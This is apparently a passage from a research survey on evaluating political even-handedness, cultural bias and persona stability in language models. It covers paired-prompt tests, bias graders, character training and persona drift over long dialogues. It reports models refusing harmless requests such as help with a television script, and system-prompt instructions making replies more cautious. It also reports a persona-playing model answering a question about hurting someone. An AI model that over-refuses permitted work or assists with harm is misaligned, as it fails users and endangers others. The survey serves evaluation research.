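All these results come from models that are now old or fairly small. Khan and colleagues tested models from around 2024, and the 2026 study of the Political Compass used open models first released in 2025. In the 2026 study, larger models followed personas better than smaller ones, so today's largest models might do better still, but GPT-5's weak response to cultural prompting makes this less certain.

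### From stated values to conduct

Even a stable questionnaire score would matter to users only if it predicted how the model treats them, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that it does. People's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but that does not establish the same link for a model. Yao and colleagues found that the link can be weak even among people.

A model's survey answers can also differ from its behavior because choosing a numbered option and writing several paragraphs of advice are different tasks, which may draw on different parts of its training. Developers also train chat models to describe themselves in particular ways. The many replies in Röttger and colleagues' sample that denied having opinions probably reflect this training, and they are weak evidence of how the same models would help someone write a political speech.

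Debevc and colleagues tested whether political personas that shift a model's position on the political compass also affect how it detects hate speech. The models judged 13,320 examples aimed at ten groups, including Muslims, women and white people. Personas that had moved the larger models by several points on the compass had only modest effects on these judgments. The choice of persona, its wording and the surrounding context each shifted the average probability of a "hate speech" verdict by 0.02 to 0.14.

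These averages combine all ten groups, so opposite changes could cancel out. A persona might make a model stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims without changing the average much. The test shows that a large change on the compass does not always produce a large overall change in moderation, but it does not rule out unfairness to particular groups.

Prompts can still affect advice directly. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. Telling the models which culture they came from also seemed to affect their judgement, but the effect depended on the model. A value survey would not measure these differences in which users are told to seek help.

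Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on many variations of what users are likely to ask and limiting conclusions to that use. For culture, this could mean grading the advice a model writes, as Arif and colleagues did. For politics, it could mean asking a model to argue for opposing positions and comparing the results.

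## Paired prompts: testing for political even-handedness

A paired-prompt test measures how a model helps people on opposite sides of a dispute, rather than asking for its opinions. The tester makes the same request twice, once from each political position, and a grader compares the two replies. The method closely fits the definition of even-handedness but misses some kinds of bias that other tests detect better.

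### One request from two sides

Anthropic illustrates the method with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Suppose one user asks a model to argue that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and another asks for the same argument for the Republican approach. Both get 400 words, but the first response cites figures on insurance coverage and raises no objections, while the second has no figures and begins every paragraph by conceding a point to critics.

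The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both users got similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Here they did not, so the pair fails. The grader also checks each reply for opposing perspectives, such as caveats and counterarguments, and finds them only in the reply to the Republican. It records refusals separately, and neither reply is one.

Now suppose the model gives the Republican figures too and drops the concessions. The main score measures symmetry, so two equally one-sided essays pass on even-handedness, although neither user learns of any objections.

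### Anthropic's test of six models

In November 2025 Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks included writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes, giving opinions, and evaluating evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies with opposing views | Refusals | System prompt | Reasoning before replying |
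|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | at most 31% | at most 9% | none | lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% | xAI's | on |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Claude.ai's | off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Claude.ai's | off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | at most 31% | at most 9% | none | low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Meta's | – |

(Anthropic first gave 28% for Sonnet 4.5's opposing views and corrected it to 35% later that month.)

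Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in fewer than half of its replies, so a high score doesn't mean that a typical reply is balanced. Omitting opposing views is not necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

Differences in system prompts make the ranking hard to interpret. The Claude models' prompt included instructions to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system prompt. Anthropic says that such prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so the missing instructions may partly explain why GPT-5 scored 5 or 6 pp below the Claude models, although Gemini scored highest without any. Reasoning probably matters less, since turning it on did not significantly improve the Claude models' results. Businesses that build on Claude can also replace Anthropic's instructions with their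 own, and the scores do not measure even-handedness under those replacements.

The headline score also doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama 4 treated about a third of pairs unevenly, but it could have favoured one party throughout or different parties at random.

### How reliable the grader is

Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade its products against competitors' products, so it compared Sonnet 4.5's grades with those of two other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

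When most pairs pass, graders will often agree by chance. Across the six models, about 90% of pairs counted as even-handed. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the model graders' 92% agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the human exercise had a similar pass rate, people agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The model graders may be more consistent than people because they share a standard, but that standard could still be wrong.

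When Anthropic used GPT-5 to check Claude's grading on 250 prompts, the two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply merely said that the issue was complex or one argument was notably more persuasive than the other. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader applies the instructions.

Anthropic acknowledges further limits. The topics come mainly from US politics, and every topic counts equally, regardless of how much voters care about it. Each test covers only one reply, and scores may vary somewhat between runs.

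### Scores from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are almost the same as those from 2025 and leave the test little room to show improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its overall results on bias and integrity as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8.

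Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley ran Anthropic's public paired prompts on other companies' models for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 itself 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%.

Grok 4.3's result is a large drop from the 96% that Grok 4 scored in Anthropic's test. The change of grader may explain part of the drop, and the two tests may also have configured the models differently. But Grok 4.3 also did worse than Grok 4.1 Fast, another model from the same company, on the 2026 paper's own measures, so some of the decline is probably real. A developer can't assume that a new version of a model is as even-handed as the last.

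### OpenAI's test of single replies

A model that flatters both sides equally can pass a paired-prompt test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test better suited to catching this, because it grades every reply separately. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes a claim that the country "is being invaded". The neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests.

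GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user did not ask for that, and refusing without a good reason.

OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of GPT-4o and o3. The older models' worst scores were already low, at 0.107 and 0.138, but the scale is hard to interpret because even the reference replies OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

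Charged liberal questions affected the models more than charged conservative ones. This could reflect a political lean in the models or a difference in how provocative the questions are. The liberal question about the border accuses the government of racism and mentions dying children, while the conservative one asks why the country doesn't use its military. Anthropic's method controls for this difference better because its paired requests match more closely.

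OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies, including those about code, recipes and homework, show signs of political bias. If, hypothetically, 1% of replies concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased under this estimate. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, so a user who often discusses politics would encounter bias more often than the estimate suggests. The evaluation also excludes web search behaviour, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

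### Requests that take no side

Users often name a topic without asking for a particular side, as when they request a blog post about AI regulation. A test whose prompts always specify a side can't show which side the model favors when the prompt doesn't specify one.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured these default stances in *IssueBench*. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every template with every version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models from late 2024. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, also classified the stance of every reply.

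When the request was neutral, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of these and positive or negative on 111. Taking a side is sometimes desirable, because 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. But the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree. It rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion.

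The positive and negative versions work much like paired prompts. When asked to write positively, GPT-4o-mini usually did so on 167 issues, and when asked to write negatively, it usually did so on 197. Much of that difference could come from the issues that are crimes or hateful ideologies, which a model should be reluctant to praise.

The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote only positive things about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request (correlation −0.65). The crimes probably strengthen this correlation too, since models readily condemn them and almost never praise them. Even so, the correlation suggests that a user who disagrees with a model's default stance may get a weaker text.

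On 77 issues in the positive version and 86 in the negative version, GPT-4o-mini usually followed the instruction but also mentioned the other side, which the user had not asked for. Röttger and colleagues count this as a mild distortion of the user's request, while Anthropic treats a lack of opposing perspectives as a possible sign of bias. Mentioning the other side can therefore count against a model in one test and for it in the other. Which is right depends on the task, since an explanatory article usually needs opposing views and a debating speech is better without them.

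For 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They scored support from −1 (everyone opposes) to 1 (everyone supports). The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On some issues, the models' scores fell outside the range between the two parties. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, for example, at −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47.

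The comparison relies on volunteers, and the 20 issues may not be typical of US politics. Its result does match users' perceptions, since both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in a study that Harrison (2025) describes. The cause of the slant is unclear. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without any partisan aim.

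The eight models had very similar stances overall, and the clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen-2.5-72B, developed by a Chinese company, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the others leaned negative. All these models are now about two years old, so the results are a better guide to how default stances work than to which stances current models have.

### Training on slanted replies with labels

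Developers may be unable to avoid slanted training data, but they could tell the model about the slant. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested this with replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive profile, Claude wrote strong replies to progressive requests and weak replies to conservative ones, and under a conservative profile it did the reverse.

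The researchers then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 6,300 of these replies:

- The baseline version saw only the requests and replies.
- The labelled version also saw a line before each request describing the editorial profile behind the reply.
- The shuffled-label version saw the same kind of line, but with the profiles assigned at random, so that they told the model nothing about the reply.

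In the test, the label described an evaluator who presents all political perspectives with equal rigour, a label that never appeared in the training data. A model trained without labels can learn only that people want uneven replies, whereas one trained with accurate labels can learn that the unevenness depends on who is evaluating, and may drop it for an unbiased evaluator. The shuffled labels are a control to show whether the extra text would have helped even if it carried no information.

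Averaged over five training runs, the baseline version scored 49.8% for even-handedness on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the shuffled-label version 49.4% and the labelled version 64.8%. The shuffled labels did not raise the score, so the gain of about 15 percentage points must come from labels that matched the replies. The labelled version also refused less often than the baseline (0.5% compared with 3.8%) and hedged more evenly across the two replies in a pair.

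However, the original Llama model scored 82.0% with the same unbiased instruction and no extra training. The slanted replies had cost the baseline version 32 pp, and accurate labels prevented less than half of that loss. The method could limit the harm from slanted data that a developer has to use, but this experiment gives no reason to add such data. (The original model did refuse more often, at 8.7%.)

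The baseline's score may also be the result of training that taught the model to be erratic rather than to favour one party. Each request came with one reply, which could be strong or weak depending on the profile. A model that imitated both kinds at random would give the two sides equally good replies about half the time. Real training data are more likely to lean in one direction, and labels might work better or worse on such data. A developer would also need to know the slant of each text to label it.

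Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results, and a closely related model had written the training replies. Harris and colleagues warn that the grader may favour the related model's style, and they treat the results as an indication of direction only.

### Rewarding consistent treatment

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports an attempt to train a model to be more even-handed. Unlike Anthropic's prompt pairs, its pairs make the same request about two subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan.

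For example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms, including colonialism, persecution and the cover-up of abuse. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised only particular laws and movements. Someone who saw only one of these replies might not notice anything partisan.

The researchers scored such pairs in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures how similar the two replies are in tone and framing. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly and fully the replies do what the user asked. The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score averages separate ratings for each reply. A model that gave both sides half the help they asked for could get the same score as one that helped the left fully and refused the right. Only a score near 100% guarantees that both sides got help.

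A model trained only for consistent tone could learn to hedge every answer, and one trained only for helpfulness could learn to adopt whatever slant the user wants. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-14B for both at once, with about 500 prompts for each. For the sentiment prompts, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced but useless reply received no reward.

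| Test | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% | 90% | 91% |

The result on Anthropic's pairs is the most convincing, because other people designed that test and its requests have a different form. The researchers also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 in the tests, so the model can't have succeeded merely by learning one judge's preferences. A small model trained for even-handedness beat much larger ones that were not, which suggests that uneven treatment is fairly easy to reduce when developers train against it.

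For comparison, the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions as a system prompt. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell at about the same rate. The instructions seem to have made the replies more alike partly by making them more cautious.

For each topic, a language model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample reply, and the reward was highest for a reply midway between them, which counted as balanced. If the left-leaning sample were mild and the right-leaning one extreme, that midpoint would be right of center. The researchers checked the samples for such problems but did not try samples written by people.

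The choice of pairs is also debatable. Treating Islam and Christianity as political counterparts assumes that a fair model would criticise both in the same way. One could argue that harsh attacks on a minority religion put its members at greater risk, so a model may reasonably take more care with such attacks. The score would count that care as bias. All 50 test pairs come from US or Western politics, so users elsewhere might need quite different pairs.

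### Whether a model can be politically neutral

Such disputes support the broader argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) that no model can be fully neutral, defined as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not every political view accepts. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the centre is a political position too. Staying silent also favours whichever side is already stronger.

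They add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects on society are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. Neutrality is also technically hard to achieve because training data and raters introduce human biases. Even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased reply, since its output varies by chance.

Fisher and colleagues still want developers to approximate neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. In a single reply, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. Across a whole system, a developer can treat all users and topics alike, mirror each user's views, or publish the system's biases. The eighth option is a market where people can choose among models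 with different leanings.

Every option has a cost. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, and a reply with every viewpoint may overwhelm the reader. A model that mirrors its users gives them control but may reinforce what they already believe. (These costs are the researchers' judgements. Their experiment measured only which approach each model took.)

Paired-prompt tests check whether a model treats both sides alike, so a model that argues for each user's position with equal enthusiasm could pass them. OpenAI's test would penalise the same model for amplifying the user's slant.

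One reply to the impossibility argument is that developers don't need to promise the kind of neutrality it rules out. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible because institutions always influence which views flourish. The points about silence and uncertain consequences both concern effects. A developer could accept them and still commit to a procedure, such as putting equal effort into both healthcare arguments. Evaluators can test that commitment by comparing the two replies, without having to define a neutral point on the political spectrum.

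Fisher and colleagues accept that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind them. Their point about random variation is weaker than the rest of their argument. It implies that some replies will be biased, but developers may still be able to make such replies rare.

Their argument remains strong against any claim that a test is free of politics, because someone has to choose the topics, decide which requests are opposites and define comparable help. Publishing those choices lets others challenge them, and Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions. Fisher and colleagues go further and propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions and their possible sources, with separate versions for different countries.

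### The false-balance objection

Equal treatment can also mislead people when the evidence is unequal. Fisher and colleagues list this among the costs of presenting every viewpoint, and their experiment includes a possible example. They asked models for opinions on statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bans slavery and torture, among other things. They thought models should answer directly. GPT-4o did so in 64.6% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%.

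Other models showed too little balance. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its replies to contested political questions, compared with 8% for Llama 3.3. Both sets of figures are rough, because GPT-4o sorted the replies and its labels matched those of human annotators only 75% of the time on a small sample.

Developers answer the objection by limiting where balance applies. Anthropic wants Claude to stay factually accurate on every topic and to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* similarly claims that its method affects only the contested gap between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. It concedes that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus. It suggests an alternative target, the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen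 people deliberate and recommend a policy.

These are sensible rules, but the tests don't check whether models follow them. Anthropic's three scores, OpenAI's five faults and IssueBench's stances do not include a separate measure of factual accuracy. A model could therefore become more even-handed and less truthful without any of these results showing it.

The risk is greatest when users ask about evidence. Suppose one user asks what research supports the claim that human activity is warming the climate, and another asks what research supports the opposite claim. Accurate replies will give the first user much stronger evidence. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong, so it might fail this pair. A model could pass by exaggerating the weak case or playing down the strong one. The problem is smaller for persuasive essays, because the user has asked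 for advocacy, though an essay can still contain false claims.

A better test would score accuracy separately and check whether the model applied the same standard of evidence to both sides. The climate replies could then differ in strength and still count as even-handed. This would work less well for questions where the evidence is disputed, such as how gun laws affect crime, because graders with different politics may disagree about which reply is accurate. Testers could recruit graders from both parties and report how often they disagree.

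## Stress tests: long conversations and contrary instructions

Most of the tests described so far grade a model's reply to a single message, but users may also tell an assistant to change its manner, or talk to it for hours. Researchers have studied both kinds of pressure mainly with personas, which are characters or manners that a developer assigns to a model, such as a sarcastic assistant or a vampire from a novel. Personas are convenient to test because they are easy to recognise in a transcript, but a model can drop its persona and remain tactful, or keep it and become tactless.

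### How character training works

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models toward written descriptions of character but have not published the full procedures. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first open method for this training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B toward each of 11 personas separately, including a loving persona that validates feelings, a "flourishing" persona that tells hard truths for humanity's benefit, and sycophantic, poetic and malicious personas.

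The procedure starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the persona. For example, the humorous constitution includes a statement about teasing people gently as long as it stays respectful. The researchers wrote these lists by hand and revised them after testing early models.

Maiya and colleagues then use the constitution to produce comparison data without human raters. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The training examples omit the constitution, so the model learns to reply in character without being told to. They call this stage distillation.

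This kind of training is meant to change a reply's manner more than its content. The original Llama model refused in one short sentence when asked where to buy steroids. The version trained to be loving also declined, but gently suggested healthier approaches.

In the last stage, the distilled model generates text about its own character. It answers each of ten prompts 1,000 times, including a request for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts completes the training. Maiya and colleagues call this introspection, but the texts don't have to be accurate self-descriptions to be useful for training. They restate the constitution in the model's typical wording and add details that the constitution lacks. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for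 "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

To test how broadly the training had affected each model, the researchers gave it two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model inferred the choice from the reply. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Both the loving and the flourishing models became less likely to choose traits like arrogance, although their constitutions focus on desired behaviour. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

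### Telling a model to drop its manner

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their personas by adding to each of 500 ordinary prompts one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They compared character training to distillation alone, activation steering, and a system prompt containing the constitution.

To score the replies, they trained a classifier, a small language model that labels each reply with one of the 11 personas. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only when the classifier finds most of a persona's replies and rarely gives that persona's label to other replies. If a model falls back into the usual tone of a helpful assistant, the classifier makes more mistakes and the score drops.

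Models given their persona only by a system prompt often fell back in this way. Activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training had the highest average score across the three models, and the full procedure did better than distillation alone.

Another test checked whether the trained model kept its persona when an earlier reply in the conversation lacked it. The original model answered the first message in its ordinary tone, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's scores for this second reply, followed by the share of comparisons in which a judge model found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than each alternative's. All figures are averages over the 11 personas.

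| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after "Tell me more", distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after "Tell me more", full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

GLM-4.5-Air judged coherence and had also written the replies used in distillation, so it may have scored replies in its own style higher. Such a bias would not easily explain the advantage over distillation alone, since the distillation-only models were trained on the same replies.

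The classifier has a different weakness. It must always choose one of the 11 personas, so a leftover trace of a style can be enough for it to choose correctly. It could still identify a loving model from a few affectionate words after the model's replies had stopped addressing what the user said.

The eight instructions also call for different behavior. One tells the model to respond in the way that "feels most like you", which a character-trained model can arguably obey by staying in character. Another is "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A model that stays poetic after this second instruction has ignored a reasonable request, but its response also counts as a success in the averaged score.

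Whether a trait should persist despite a contrary instruction depends on the trait. Someone who writes "skip the sympathy and tell me the dose" should get the dose without sympathy. But if a user asks for a summary of a healthcare debate that makes one party look foolish, a developer may want the model to stay even-handed. Maiya and colleagues did not test that case. None of their personas concerns politics or culture, although Anthropic's list of traits includes discussing politics objectively.

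They report that character training does not reduce general ability, except with the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. This is roughly right for Llama and Gemma, but Qwen's results varied by test. With the loving persona, its score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on WinoGrande, which tests reasoning. The flourishing persona, which favours candour over comfort, lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score almost as much, to 47.9%, so warmth is probably not the cause of the drop. These multiple-choice tests also did not include sad or mistaken users, the groups with whom Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worst.

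### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

A persona can also weaken when nobody objects to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other. One might be told to reply only in French, and the other, playing the user, to be joyful.

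After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round and replaced the simulated user's message with a test question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A short program then calculated a stability score between 0 and 1, the probability that the answer was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts that programs could check this way, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

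Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less, with a significant decline within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Llama even began to follow the other copy's instruction, so a copy told to speak French might have become joyful because its partner was told to be. A similar effect could lead an assistant to pick up a hostile user's tone, but Li and colleagues did not test this with people. They repeated the test with a simulated user that had no instruction, to check that the user's instruction was not causing the drift.

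Their proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it generates the next token (a word or part of a word). In each part of the network that does this, called an attention head, the weights α on all earlier tokens add up to 1. The system prompt's share when the model generates token t is the sum of the weights on the prompt's n tokens:

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

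The measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The number of tokens alone does not explain this pattern. If attention were spread evenly, the share for a 100-token prompt would fall steadily as the conversation grew, from 10% at 1,000 tokens to 5% at 2,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the other speaker's text matters more than the model's own, because it introduces material unlike what the model would have written.

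The evidence for this explanation is limited. The researchers illustrate the pattern with one attention head in Llama-2-7B, a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured, and acknowledge that it shows only that drift and fading attention occur together. They also found that increasing attention to the system prompt during generation balanced stability and performance better than repeating the prompt before each user message. This improvement is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to an instruction could strengthen its effect regardless of why it had weakened.

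### A hundred rounds with fictional characters

The chatbots in that experiment date from 2023. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in much longer dialogues. Six were open models with 4 to 49 billion weights, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, and also held the same conversations without a persona.

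Every dialogue had 102 rounds. Persona-directed dialogues consisted of interview questions, such as where the character grew up. Goal-oriented dialogues used real requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon, from Kirk and colleagues' preference dataset, PRISM. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, the character's style, and whether the model stayed in character.

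All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further in the goal-oriented ones. A model playing a vampire has less opportunity to express the persona when asked for a shortbread recipe than when asked about the vampire's childhood. The model also has to be useful, and the most useful recipe may be the one it would have written without the persona.

The models mostly returned to their default manner instead of becoming erratic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues identified word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the same model's replies without a persona. After a full dialogue, they found 41% fewer such patterns, even though the longest dialogues used less than three-quarters of the text that the models can process at once. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

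Some of the loss was an improvement, because models playing a character were at first more likely to answer harmful questions than the same models without one. At the start of a dialogue, Gemma-3-27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds it refused the same question. The persona-directed dialogues also made models refuse harmless requests more often. When playing a witch, Gemma-3-27B eventually refused to help stage a massacre for a television show.

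The return to default behaviour suggests that empathy may fade if it comes only from a system prompt. Training could make empathy part of the default and so less likely to fade. The results from character training fit this idea, as does Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that prompting for warmth had less consistent effects than training for it. But Maiya and colleagues' "Tell me more" test had only two turns, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not compare prompted personas with trained ones.

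Their dialogues also differ from real ones. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so they did not depend on the model's replies. A conversation of 102 rounds is also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use.

### When the system prompt loses the persona

A fault in the surrounding software can look much like drift. In February 2026, a personal assistant named Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It had just processed a series of "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt an assistant to check for pending tasks. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) initially suspected that these repeated messages had displaced the persona.

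That turned out to be wrong. When he kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, none of 46 tests reproduced the failure, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word. The assistant's software had included the persona when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one. The resumed session still contained the earlier conversation, which included plenty of text about Paul.

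Fraile Navarro then deliberately removed the persona. He counted a session as a failure if the model treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise that it was in a chat with the user, or replied with the code it used to acknowledge heartbeats.

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 heartbeat | 10 of 10 |
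| First turn only | 3 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 heartbeats | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |

One heartbeat caused as many failures as fifteen, so failures did not increase with length, but the content of the conversation mattered. After an exchange with a person that showed plenty of Paul's character, the model never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system prompt. Heartbeats are both automated and impersonal, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the failures. Restoring the persona to the system prompt prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions.

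The user could not always tell that something was wrong. When the user objected, as in the original incident, 13 of 37 affected sessions returned to normal conversation. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked "who am I talking to right now?" after such recoveries. The model answered as Paul in 1 of 18 sessions, and in all 17 sessions where the persona had stayed in the system prompt. He devised this way of sorting the answers after coders disagreed about the original categories, which had given similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

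Answering "I'm Claude" is accurate, and the study, which covers one model and one software setup, did not measure whether the replies also lost Paul's tone. Still, instructions about empathy or political balance could disappear from a system prompt in the same way while the conversation looked normal. A developer investigating a lost trait should therefore check what text the software sent to the model before blaming the conversation's length.

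### What a drift score measures

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured drift in conversations where a model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Researchers use such simulated students to test teaching software. The student told a friend about the school day over 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four judge models used a standard psychological questionnaire to rate 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. The researchers averaged the four ratings for each symptom and added the averages to get a total between 0 and 54.

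In the first four messages of an invented conversation, the student describes losing a worksheet and abandons a story about maths halfway through. The judges rate distractibility at 3, 3, 2 and 2, which averages 2.5, and the averages for all 18 symptoms add up to 27. In the next four messages, the student mentions the worksheet again but tells the story in order, and the total is 22. In the last four, the student calmly plans the week's homework, and the total is 8. The drift over the whole conversation is 8 − 27 = −19.

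This number means that the student showed fewer symptoms at the end than at the beginning, not that the replies became less helpful or less pleasant. A model that portrayed the student badly throughout would have a drift of zero. The change of subject may explain part of the fall, because planning homework gives the student fewer chances to show symptoms than describing a chaotic lesson. Real students' scores might also fall somewhat, but the experiment had no human conversations for comparison.

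### When and how to remind a model of its role

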